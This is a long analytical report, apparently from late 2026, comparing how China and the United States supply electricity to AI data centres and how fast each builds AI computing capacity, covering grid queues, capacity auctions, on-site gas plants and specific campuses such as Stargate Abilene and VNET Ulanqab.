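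China's best wind, solar and hydropower sites are in the west and north, while most electricity users are in the east. China links them with ultra-high-voltage lines. Doubling a line's voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the heat lost in the wire to a quarter. Xinhua Silk Road counts 46 of these lines, and the NEA says 25 of them use direct current, which suits long routes with few stops. China can now send 340 GW from west to east, according to China Services Info's *China records historic green power shift*. That is about a fifth of the country's peak demand, and the government aims for more than 420 GW by 2030.

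Coal plants provide the reserve, as operators can raise their output when the wind drops or the sun sets. In the first nine months of 2026 coal supplied 49.1% of China's electricity, according to the NEA, after falling below half for the first time earlier in the year. Total generation was about 7,500 TWh, so China's coal plants ran on average at about 43% of their roughly 1.3 TW capacity. Since 2024 the government has paid coal plants partly for being available, which makes it worthwhile to keep them open while they run less.

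Chinese factories make most of the world's solar panels and batteries, and nearly all the transformers and other heavy equipment that China's grid needs. Chinese developers therefore avoid the long waits for imported equipment that delay projects elsewhere.

### How much of the capacity is spare

The average number of hours that power plants run is a poor guide to spare capacity, which is the extra power the system could supply when demand is highest. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so building more of them lowers the average even if no plant stands idle. Chinese plants ran for an average of 3,119 hours in 2025, or 36% of the year, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity*. That was 312 hours fewer than in 2024, and the average fell again in 2026.

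A winter evening with little wind is a better test of China's spare capacity. The China Electricity Council expected demand to peak at 1.57 to 1.63 TW in the second half of 2026 (Sxcoal, *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY*, 2026). At the end of October, China had 4.16 TW of installed capacity, including 1.33 TW of solar and 0.71 TW of wind (每日经济新闻, *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%*, 2026). Without solar and wind, about 2.1 TW remains, made up of coal, hydropower, gas and nuclear plants. If 15% of that were under repair or short of water, 1.8 TW would be available, about 200 GW more than the expected peak. Batteries could add up to 167 GW, but only for about two and a half hours.

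Goldman Sachs analysts forecast in November 2025 that by 2030 China's spare capacity would be more than three times the power demand of all the world's data centres. Commentators usually quote the forecast spare capacity as about 400 GW. The forecast is plausible, but it depends on China continuing to build. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein expect Chinese electricity consumption to reach 13,500 TWh in 2030, a quarter more than in 2026. If peak demand grew as fast, it would reach about 2 TW. Even if China kept adding 110 GW a year of plants other than wind and solar, spare capacity on a windless evening would stay at about 200 GW. The rest of Goldman's 400 GW would have to come mainly from batteries. That is also possible, since battery capacity grew by 63% in the year to September 2026.

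Half of Goldman's figure would still be far more than Chinese AI is likely to need, since all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 need only about 30 GW. But other customers are competing for the new supply. China's electricity demand rose by about 490 TWh in 2025, or 56 GW on average, nearly half of what that year's new plants could produce. Car charging and battery swapping used 150 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier, according to the NEA's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). Internet data services, the category that covers many data centres, used 89 TWh.

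### What data centres pay

Some reports put the price of power for Chinese data centres at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, while others say Chinese industry pays more for it than American industry does. Both can be right, because they describe different customers. The 3-cent rate applies only to certain data centres in inland provinces, where power is cheap to generate and local governments subsidise the bill.

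Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters found that industrial bills in China were on average 30% lower than in the United States. American industrial customers pay 8 to 9 cents on average, so the Chinese average would be about 6 cents, twice the subsidised rate. Other averages are higher, depending on the exchange rate, the size of the customer and whether they include grid charges and levies. China also charges businesses more to keep household bills low. Ordinary Chinese factories probably pay about as much as American ones, or somewhat less, with only data centres in favoured places paying less than half.

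Some data centres can save money with a direct line to a nearby wind or solar farm. By the end of September the authorities had approved 12 such projects for computing sites, according to the NEA, and 24 provinces had published rules for direct lines.

Even the largest difference in electricity prices matters less than the cost of the chips. An H100e that needs 1.5 kilowatts of site capacity uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous running. That costs about $400 at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and $1,200 at 9 cents. Over five years, the lower price would save about $4,000, a tenth of the roughly $40,000 that a chip and its share of a server cost. Cheap power is worth more to owners of Chinese chips, which use more electricity for the same compute.

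### How much data centres will use by 2030

BloombergNEF expects data centres to use about 2% of China's electricity in 2030 and almost 7% of America's. It also expects them to account for 6% of the growth in Chinese demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38% in the United States. The American grid therefore has to grow largely because of data centres, while China's is growing mainly to supply factories and electric cars.

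Forecasts for China vary widely, though.

| Forecaster | Data-centre demand in China, 2030 | Share of Chinese demand |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | About 270 TWh | 2% |
| Bernstein | About 400 TWh | 3% |
| Wood Mackenzie | 479 TWh | 3.5% |
| NEA | 800 TWh | 6% |

The table uses Bernstein's 13,500 TWh for total demand wherever a forecaster gave only a share or only an amount. The NEA's forecast from October 2026 is the highest and would put China's share close to America's.

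The NEA is probably counting more computing than the others. It expects computing to add at least 100 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030, so its 2025 figure can't be much above 300 TWh. Internet data services used only about 76 TWh that year, so the NEA must be including a lot of other computing, perhaps in telecoms networks and companies' own server rooms. Electricity use by internet data services grew by 41% in the first ten months of 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 420 TWh in 2030, close to the forecasts from Bernstein and Wood Mackenzie. A share of 3% to 4% therefore seems more likely than 2%, unless a shortage of chips slows construction.

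Even the NEA's 800 TWh a year would average only 91 GW. The capacity China added in 2025 could supply that much alone, although other customers already use nearly half of its output.

### Power in the wrong place

Data centres strain electricity supply in some parts of China more than national totals suggest. They use about 1% of the country's electricity but accounted for over 60% of the growth in demand in Gui'an, a data-centre hub in the south-western province of Guizhou, according to 央视网's *从前10个月全社会用电量“增”透视中国经济向稳向新行 数字经济正成为新引擎* (2026). In the eastern manufacturing province of Jiangsu, they accounted for more than 30% of the growth in October. The China Electricity Council expects the country as a whole to have enough power this winter, but warns that supplies could be tight in some places at peak hours if severe cold spreads or fuel runs short.

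When the transmission lines out of a region are full, grid operators tell wind and solar farms to produce less, which is called curtailment. China wasted 6.6% of its potential solar output this way in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier, Reuters reported. Tibet wasted 34% of its solar and 30% of its wind power. For all of 2025, officials expected China to use more than 94% of its wind and solar output, according to Xinhua Silk Road (2025). At 94%, the waste would be about 145 TWh, nearly twice what internet data services used that year.

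Most of this wasted power comes in bursts, often around midday, so a data centre would need batteries or a grid connection the rest of the time. China is adding both, and its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme is bringing data centres closer to the wind and solar farms.

Underused coal plants are the easiest to run day and night, but using them more would raise emissions. Supplying the NEA's 800 TWh entirely from coal, at about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, would emit about 720 million tonnes a year, around 6% of China's current emissions. But renewables provided nearly 90% of the increase in generation in the first nine months of 2026, and coal generation was lower in July, August and September than a year earlier. A cooler summer than the previous one in eastern and central China held down the use of air conditioning, so coal generation could rise again in a hotter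 year.

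## America's electricity supply for AI

American developers that request a gigawatt of grid power can expect to wait three to seven years, unlike their Chinese counterparts. The United States has plenty of cheap natural gas, but power plants, power lines and transformers take time to build, and grid operators must complete studies before connecting new customers. AI companies are increasingly building their own power plants instead, although this usually costs more.

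### Why ample gas isn't enough

A grid operator has to meet demand in the worst hours of the year, so it counts each plant only at the share of nameplate capacity it expects to be available then. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts nuclear plants at 95% of capacity, coal at 84%, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. Meeting a steady demand of 1 GW in those hours would take about 1.3 GW of gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar farms, before any reserve.

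The United States has added a net 172 GW of nameplate capacity since 2010, but much of the new capacity was wind and solar, while coal plants closed. CSIS estimates that national capacity, counted by PJM's method, stayed flat or may have fallen. This did little harm while demand was also flat. Now that demand is growing, a new gigawatt of data centres generally needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

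America's electricity supply is growing slowly. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), a SemiAnalysis report based on data for 40,000 generating units, forecasts that the country will add only about 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can count on. It forecasts less than 10 GW a year of new gas plants in 2026 and 2027, because too few are far enough along in construction.

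### A one-gigawatt request, step by step

If a developer asks for 1 GW for a new data centre, the grid operator or local utility first simulates the network at peak demand with the data centre added and lists the lines and substations that would overload. It then estimates the cost of upgrading them, and the developer decides whether to go ahead.

The simulation is slow mainly because so many other projects are waiting for one. Joining the queue costs little, so developers file speculative requests or apply to connect the same project in several places. In October 2025 data centres were seeking 143.5 GW of connections in Texas, where the highest demand ever recorded was 85.9 GW, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects behind it, because those studies assumed the departing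 project would pay for certain upgrades.

The utility then has to build the upgrades, and waiting for equipment can delay the work even after the utility has promised a date. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that agree to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because they can't get large transformers or high-voltage circuit breakers any sooner. The utilities often pay no penalty for the delay.

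If the region has no spare generating capacity, someone also has to build a power plant. The plant needs its own connection study, a turbine, and a transformer to raise its output to grid voltage. Turbine makers have long order books. GE Vernova, one of the three largest, ended 2025 with orders for 83 GW, enough work to last into 2029, according to *The sprint* (2026), a study by the Dutch bank Rabobank.

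| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Study and signed agreement for a power plant | 34 months (median for agreements signed in 2023) |
| Transformer for a power plant | 3 to 4 years, against about 18 months in the past |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 4 years, and up to 7 for some new orders |
| Complete gas plant | At least 4 years, and up to 6 for the most efficient type |
| Complete grid connection for a data centre, including new lines | 3 to 7 years |
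| The data-centre building itself | 1 to 2 years |

These waits overlap, since a developer can order equipment while the studies are under way, but a data centre could still be finished years before it gets power. AEP Ohio, which serves much of central Ohio, told PJM in late 2025 that it couldn't reliably supply any of the 13 GW of new data centres planned in its territory until the last quarter of 2031. In northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, CSIS put the wait at up to seven years.

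### PJM's missing seven gigawatts

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states, including Virginia. It holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year in return for a daily payment. Large customers can also be paid for promising to cut their use when supplies are tight.

In July, PJM (2026) announced the results of its latest auction, for the year beginning in June 2028. The price reached the legal cap of $325 per megawatt per day, and PJM still bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires. In the previous auction, in December 2025, the price also reached the cap, then $333.44, and PJM (2025) fell 6,623 MW short. PJM estimated that the price in that auction would have been about $530 without the cap, according to Rabobank. A few years earlier, the price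 was $28.92. The next auction is due in December 2026.

PJM's standard is to run short of electricity no more than once in ten years, which requires a reserve of about 20% above peak demand. It will have 14.7%, so the risk of blackouts will be higher than the standard allows, though blackouts aren't certain.

At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for a 1 GW data centre costs roughly $119 million a year, or $13.50 per megawatt-hour if it runs continuously. An AI company can easily afford that, but the high price attracted only 525 MW of new capacity, including upgrades to existing plants. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy concluded that the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity" (Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026). Part of the reason is that PJM held the auction less than two years before the power was due, and a new gas plant takes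 at least four.

Faster studies alone wouldn't solve this. About 57 GW of projects have finished PJM's studies and have received or signed connection agreements, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Since 2020, developers have dropped projects totalling 24 GW after signing, mostly because they couldn't get permits, equipment or finance.

Some of the high price may come from PJM's methods. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that errors in PJM's version will have cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. Correcting the model could lower bills but wouldn't deliver turbines or transformers any sooner.

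### Building a power plant beside the data centre

On-site generation lets a developer avoid most of the queue. Developers choose equipment largely by how soon it can arrive. The table shows Rabobank's figures for the time from a firm order to the start of operation.

| Source | Time | Capital cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | As little as 90 days | $3,000 to $4,000 |
| Gas engines | 12 to 24 months | $1,700 to $2,000 |
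| Solar | 18 to 36 months | $1,150 to $1,600 |
| Onshore wind | 18 to 36 months | $1,900 to $2,300 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 36 to 84 months | $2,300 to $2,500 |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit little pollution and are easier to get permits for. Gas engines work like very large car engines, and a big site may need hundreds of them. Turbines adapted from jet engines take one to two years to arrive and produce 25 to 50 MW each. Combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine, get the most electricity from the gas but take the longest to build.

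Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. For a site that draws 1 GW all year, on-site power would cost $44 million to $660 million more a year. Much of that pays for spare generators, because an isolated site can't rely on hundreds of other plants when one fails, as a grid can. Rabobank assumes that such a site installs 40% to 65% more capacity than it needs.

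OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of computing equipment and more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, which together can generate over 2.1 GW. The extra capacity is needed to run the cooling and to cover for engines under repair.

AI companies can reduce the cost by accepting more interruptions. Operators traditionally aimed to keep data centres running 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Meta aims for 99% at many of its new AI sites, which allows about 88 hours, and those sites have no backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

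The higher price is small compared with what a leading AI company can earn from the power. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that an on-site plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. It calculates that selling access to a leading model can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year, enough to pay for the plant in 20 days. That is a best case, because much of a company's compute goes to research and free users. At a tenth of the revenue and the same profit margin, the plant would still pay for itself in about 200 days.

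Permits can delay even well-funded projects. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides needs a full federal air-quality review, which can add years. Developers therefore look for lenient states. Elon Musk's xAI put its second Memphis data centre in Tennessee, just north of the state line, and its power plant in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit by treating them as temporary, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. Oracle's 1.3 GW Project Jupiter in New Mexico had to switch to fuel cells after permit delays, and its gas pipeline is also late.

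Orders for on-site power plants are far ahead of working plants. By September 2026, AI data centres had placed firm orders for 75 GW of on-site generating equipment, but Holbrook and colleagues expected such plants to be powering only about 3 GW of American computing equipment by the end of the year.

Many on-site plants will be temporary. When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. xAI planned to keep them as backup once the grid connection was ready.

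### Solar, batteries and old reactors

Solar panels are cheap and fairly quick to install, but they can't run a data centre by themselves. Matching a 1 GW site's annual consumption would take about 4 GW of panels, which would cost $4.6 billion to $6.4 billion at Rabobank's prices. That is about as much as an on-site gas plant, and it doesn't include batteries for the night. Getting through a run of cloudy days would require far more storage, or gas plants in reserve. Solar therefore works better for saving fuel at a site that has another power source.

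Batteries help most when the grid is short of power for only a few hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that each additional battery helps less as more are built. Once a region has enough four-hour batteries to cover its short evening peaks, the remaining danger is a shortage lasting longer than four hours, which another four-hour battery does little to prevent.

Restarting closed nuclear plants would provide only about 2.2 GW of steady power from three sites, and CSIS judges that every other retired American reactor is too far into demolition to reopen. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the largest of the three, Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania (835 MW). Its owner, Constellation, estimates that the restart will cost about $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt, and CSIS expects it in 2028. The other two are Palisades in Michigan (800 MW) and Duane Arnold in Iowa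 (600 MW). Small new reactors will take longer and are expected to provide less than 2 GW before 2033.

### Cutting use at peak hours

American grids have a lot of unused capacity outside peak hours. In Texas, 42% of capacity was idle for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress. A data centre that could reduce its demand during peaks could use some of that capacity without waiting for new power plants.

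Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the United States could connect about 100 GW of new data centres, more than the output of all its nuclear plants, if those data centres gave up 0.5% of their annual electricity use. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, the cuts would average 25% of a site's power and last about two hours at a time.

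For a 1 GW site, 0.5% of annual use is 44 GWh. This equals about 175 hours of cuts a year at an average of 250 MW, or nearly 90 two-hour cuts. A developer that accepted these cuts would lose far less compute than one that waited three years for a full connection, and could avoid the loss by running batteries or generators during the cuts.

The estimate depends on data centres reducing their demand whenever the grid operator asks. Training runs can slow down or pause, and companies can send some users' requests to data centres in other regions, but many cloud customers pay for uninterrupted service. The 100 GW is also a sum of regional totals, so a particular site may still need a new line or transformer even if its region has enough power plants. Factories, homes and electric cars draw on the same spare capacity, so growth in their demand leaves less for data centres.

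Varun Sivaram, who wrote the article, has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Emerald AI, which sells software for adjusting data centres' power use. The US energy secretary's advisory board was more cautious, accepting that flexible AI work could ease pressure on the grid but finding that the country would still need new firm power, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

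### Is power the binding constraint?

CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity and says the hyperscalers can't get enough power to run the chips they already have. But Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, because AI companies can afford to pay much more for it.

If CSIS's claim were strictly true, American data centres could have grown in 2026 only as fast as the power supply allowed, whatever companies were willing to pay. The best figure for that growth is a June forecast by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who expected the United States to add a record 21 GW of data centres during the year. Individual projects can be well short of their planned capacity. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is due to draw 1.2 GW but had only 0.3 GW in operation in April.

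A much lower forecast from BloombergNEF, cited by Rabobank, has capacity in the main American markets rising from 48 GW in 2025 to 78 GW in 2030, or 6 GW a year. That is hard to believe given expected chip production. The roughly 44 million H100e that American designers may produce in 2026 would need nearly 50 GW of sites, assuming 1.1 kilowatts each after a year's gain in efficiency. If the United States kept its 72% share, it would need about 35 GW. Many of these chips won't be installed until 2027, so 21 GW in 2026 is plausible, but it leaves no obvious surplus of powered sites.

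Difficulty getting power delayed many data centre projects in 2026, but overall growth remained rapid. On-site plants explain only a small part of that growth, since they supply about 3 GW of computing equipment in total. The grid must have served most of the rest, perhaps 17 GW. That is more than the 15 GW of dependable capacity the grid gains in a year, which also has to cover growth in all other demand. Data centres have been using up the grid's reserves, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the national reserve to fall below the required level by 2027.

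After that, Epoch AI's argument will depend on whether spending more increases the supply of equipment or only moves one buyer ahead of another. The evidence so far is encouraging for AI companies. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and many of the new ones make engines, which buyers can use instead of the large turbines that are in short supply.

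Forecasters disagree about how much of this equipment will be running in time. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. S&P Global Energy, cited by Rabobank, expects 22 to 32 GW of on-site power by 2030, about a quarter of new capacity. If S&P is closer, the grid would have to supply far more than it is now on course to, and power could become the main limit on American computing capacity in 2027 or 2028. Evidence from 2026 suggests that CSIS's claim was premature for the country as a whole, though it already held in places such as central Ohio.

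### New rules and who pays

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers. Large data centres fall under both, because they are final customers big enough to affect the grid across several states.

In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to speed up grid connections for large electricity users such as data centres. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees. It found that their rules appeared unjust or discriminatory, according to National Law Review's *FERC “Show Cause Orders” Seek to Accelerate Large Load Interconnections* (2026), and gave them 60 days to defend the rules or propose changes, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The orders did not go as far as the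 Trump administration wanted, Sorg and Paullin reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large new customers that didn't bring matching generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, finding that it intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). In November, PJM proposed studying new data centres and new power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators' proposals covered flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

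Some changes are already in force. FERC approved special procedures for large customers at the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, in January and June, according to the Troutman Energy Report. In November, FERC approved faster studies for about 125 GW of power plants and batteries waiting to connect to the grid run by MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, as Howland reported in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (2026).

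The dispute over costs is sharpest in PJM. Its capacity auction pays every plant the same price, so extra demand from data centres raises costs for households too. According to Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), PJM's independent market monitor attributed to data centres $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions.

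PJM asked FERC in August for permission to hold a separate auction to fill the capacity shortfall. It expects data-centre demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038, and says the plan will work only if states stop the costs from falling on other customers (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026).

In September Texas's utility commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee for data centres and gave them more time to start drawing power, as DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). The changes lower the cost of building there, but the fee would have discouraged some of the speculative requests that fill the state's connection queue.

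## Data-centre construction and installed computing power in the two countries

Waits for power have delayed many American data centres, but American companies are still building far more AI computing capacity than Chinese companies. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, and the gap has probably widened since. American companies spend much more, and the chips in their data centres do more calculation per watt. China doesn't seem to lag in construction speed.

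### What each side spends

Morgan Stanley forecast that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet would spend $630 billion on data centres and other AI investment in 2026, according to Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?*. Other estimates for the largest American technology companies range from $670 billion to $700 billion. Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet companies to invest about $70 billion in data centres, according to Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network*. That is less than Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter, $115.8 billion.

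State bodies accounted for 46% of the Chinese investment that ChinaTalk listed for 2024, using figures from the business magazine *Caijing*. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu planned to invest over 130 billion yuan, and two state-owned telecoms operators planned to invest 84.5 billion. Local governments and other state-owned companies invested at least 27.5 billion yuan from January to October. If state bodies provided the same share in 2026, Chinese spending would come to about $130 billion, a fifth of what the four American companies planned. The true state share could be lower, because the 2024 list leaves out ByteDance, or higher, because the local-government figures were very incomplete.

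American investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. As of June, the four companies and Oracle were on course to have capital spending above their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings, so the pace of building would depend more on lenders' confidence in AI. Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

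Chinese companies have less AI revenue to invest than American ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From bare ground to running chips

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is one of the best-documented large AI sites. The infrastructure company Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Builders began clearing the land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was fully running 16 months later, in late September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Each of the eight buildings holds about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and has 103 MW of IT power, which covers servers and network equipment but not cooling or electrical losses.

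On 10 September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six buildings totalling 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began running around 1 November, which would bring the campus to 824 MW and 1.02 million H100e. It based that date on how long an earlier building took to go from a similar stage of construction to operation.

Such estimates can be wrong by several months. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* counted four buildings at Abilene as probably running, but Oracle said that month that 200 MW was operational, which matches only two. The site's confirmed capacity is therefore 618 MW and 764,000 H100e.

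DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia is at a much earlier stage. In April 2026 the company was advertising for staff to manage the project from the start of construction, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Bloomberg reported a roughly 1 GW site in Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan.

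The reported order is for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Delivery could take more than a year because scarce memory limits Huawei's output and other customers want the same chips, according to Сизов's *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

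At 0.505 H100e each, 160,000 chips would provide about 81,000 H100e, or 8% of the compute at Abilene. In *Huawei Horinger*, which covers Huawei's own data centre elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI expects a new building there to hold about 76,000 of the same chips and use 135 MW of IT power. At that rate, DeepSeek's chips would need about 285 MW, or 340 to 430 MW with cooling and losses, leaving more than half of a 1 GW site's power capacity for later chips.

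A campus already running in Ulanqab is a better guide to Chinese construction. The data-centre company VNET began clearing land there in March 2024, two months before work started at Abilene. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the first building opened in July 2025, after 15 months. The chips are probably Huawei's 910C, and ByteDance may be the owner and user. The table compares the three sites, with VNET's chip numbers calculated from Epoch AI's compute estimate.

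| | Stargate, Abilene | VNET, Ulanqab | DeepSeek, Ulanqab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | May 2024 | March 2024 | No public date |
| First building running | September 2025 | July 2025 | Late 2027 or early 2028, as reported |
| Chips | About 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell | About 140,000 Ascend 910C | At least 160,000 Ascend 950DT planned |
| IT power running | 824 MW, of which 618 MW confirmed | 221 MW | None |
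| Compute running | 1.02 million H100e, of which 764,000 confirmed | 108,000 H100e | None |
| Planned size | Complete at 824 MW | 700 MW and 341,000 H100e by September 2027 | About 1 GW in total |

In December 2025 the first two operating sites had almost the same power capacity, 206 MW at Abilene and 221 MW at VNET. But Abilene had the computing power of 255,000 H100 equivalents and VNET 108,000, because VNET's Ascend 910C chips use about two and a half times as much power as Abilene's chips for the same compute.

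Abilene then quadrupled in 11 months, while VNET's running capacity appears not to have grown. VNET's first five buildings took roughly a year each from land clearing to operation, but the next four are on course to take about two years. A shortage of chips would explain the slowdown, since a company gains little from finishing a building it can't fill, but satellite images can't confirm this. The latest images date from May, so a building may have opened since.

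The first building at Huawei's Horinger campus took 20 months from land clearing to operation, which doesn't suggest especially fast construction. Three buildings are now running, with 170 MW of IT power and computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Satellite images show roofs, cooling equipment and parked cars. They are good evidence of a data centre's power capacity but poor evidence of which chips it contains, so Epoch AI has to infer the chips from what was available at the time. Its cost estimates are also weak evidence about China, because it has apparently applied the same cost per watt to Abilene, VNET and Horinger. The estimates for all three work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

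Companies in both countries have announced far more capacity than they have built. Epoch AI projected in April that Stargate's seven American sites would exceed 9 GW by 2029. Abilene, the only one running at the time, will draw about 1.2 GW when complete. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900 MW site. In China, VNET plans 10 GW by 2036. One report suggests that Huawei could eventually have 50 buildings at Horinger, but Huawei hasn't confirmed this.

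### How fast the largest sites are growing

Epoch AI found in September that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for compute every seven months. At those rates, power grows 2.3-fold and compute 3.3-fold each year, so each watt supports about 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier. That matches Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year.

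The largest data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts it at 1,246 MW of IT power and the computing power of 1.48 million H100 chips. If the IT power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 5 GW in the autumn of 2028. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, due to be finished at the end of that year, is planned at 2 GW, so keeping to the trend would take a considerably larger project.

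Huawei's Horinger site has between 5% and 7% of Colossus 2's compute, depending on which Epoch AI figure is used. VNET's campus reached 108,000 H100 equivalents about 15 months after the first Colossus, an American site, reached 100,000. The VNET campus is planned to reach 341,000 in September 2027, more than two years after Amazon's New Carlisle site reached 300,000.

A single large site matters most for training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A country with many medium-sized sites can still serve many users.

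### China's move west and its idle centres

Ulanqab and Horinger are both in Inner Mongolia, one of the regions the central government has chosen for data centres. Under Eastern Data, Western Computing, a programme begun in 2022, it named eight national hubs, several of them in inland regions with cheap land and plentiful power, such as Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. Inner Mongolia's officials are now promoting the region's wind and solar power to AI companies, according to *Inner Mongolia to turn its vast renewable energy into competitive edge* (Yuan and Guo, 2026) in the state-run *China Daily*.

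Distance matters less for AI than for some other computing. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal takes roughly two milliseconds to get from Ulanqab to Beijing. A chatbot takes seconds to write a reply, so its users wouldn't notice the delay. DeepSeek's plan to use a western site for inference therefore makes sense, although planners once saw the west mainly as a place for storage and other work that isn't urgent.

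China is also trying to link distant data centres. A test network opened in December 2025 spans about 2,000 kilometres, and Introl repeats a claim that computers linked by it achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure is hard to interpret without details of the task, because some jobs need far less communication between computers than others. Epoch AI has worked out how a developer could spread a 10 GW training run over a dozen distant sites, so the idea is feasible, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

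The westward programme has a reputation for producing idle data centres, though reliable figures are scarce. ChinaTalk's article on Chinese data-centre investment describes a surplus of chips despite China's chip shortage. Part of the problem is scale, because a cluster built when developers wanted 10,000 GPUs is much less useful to a developer that now wants 100,000. Local governments and state companies also paid for many of the centres without having AI models of their own to run.

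At the Horinger development area, servers reportedly fill about 76% of the racks, but this figure doesn't measure how much the installed servers are used. American sites also have unused capacity. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centres typically use an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

China's idle data-centre capacity in late 2026 probably consisted of older chips, small clusters and buildings with no servers, rather than large numbers of good chips. Huawei had raised its prices, and smuggled or resold Nvidia servers cost about three times what they had a year earlier. Buyers wouldn't pay those prices if they could rent suitable chips cheaply from a half-empty centre in Guizhou or Gansu. Empty buildings with power already connected would let Chinese companies install new chips quickly if Huawei or Nvidia could supply them.

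### Local opposition in the United States

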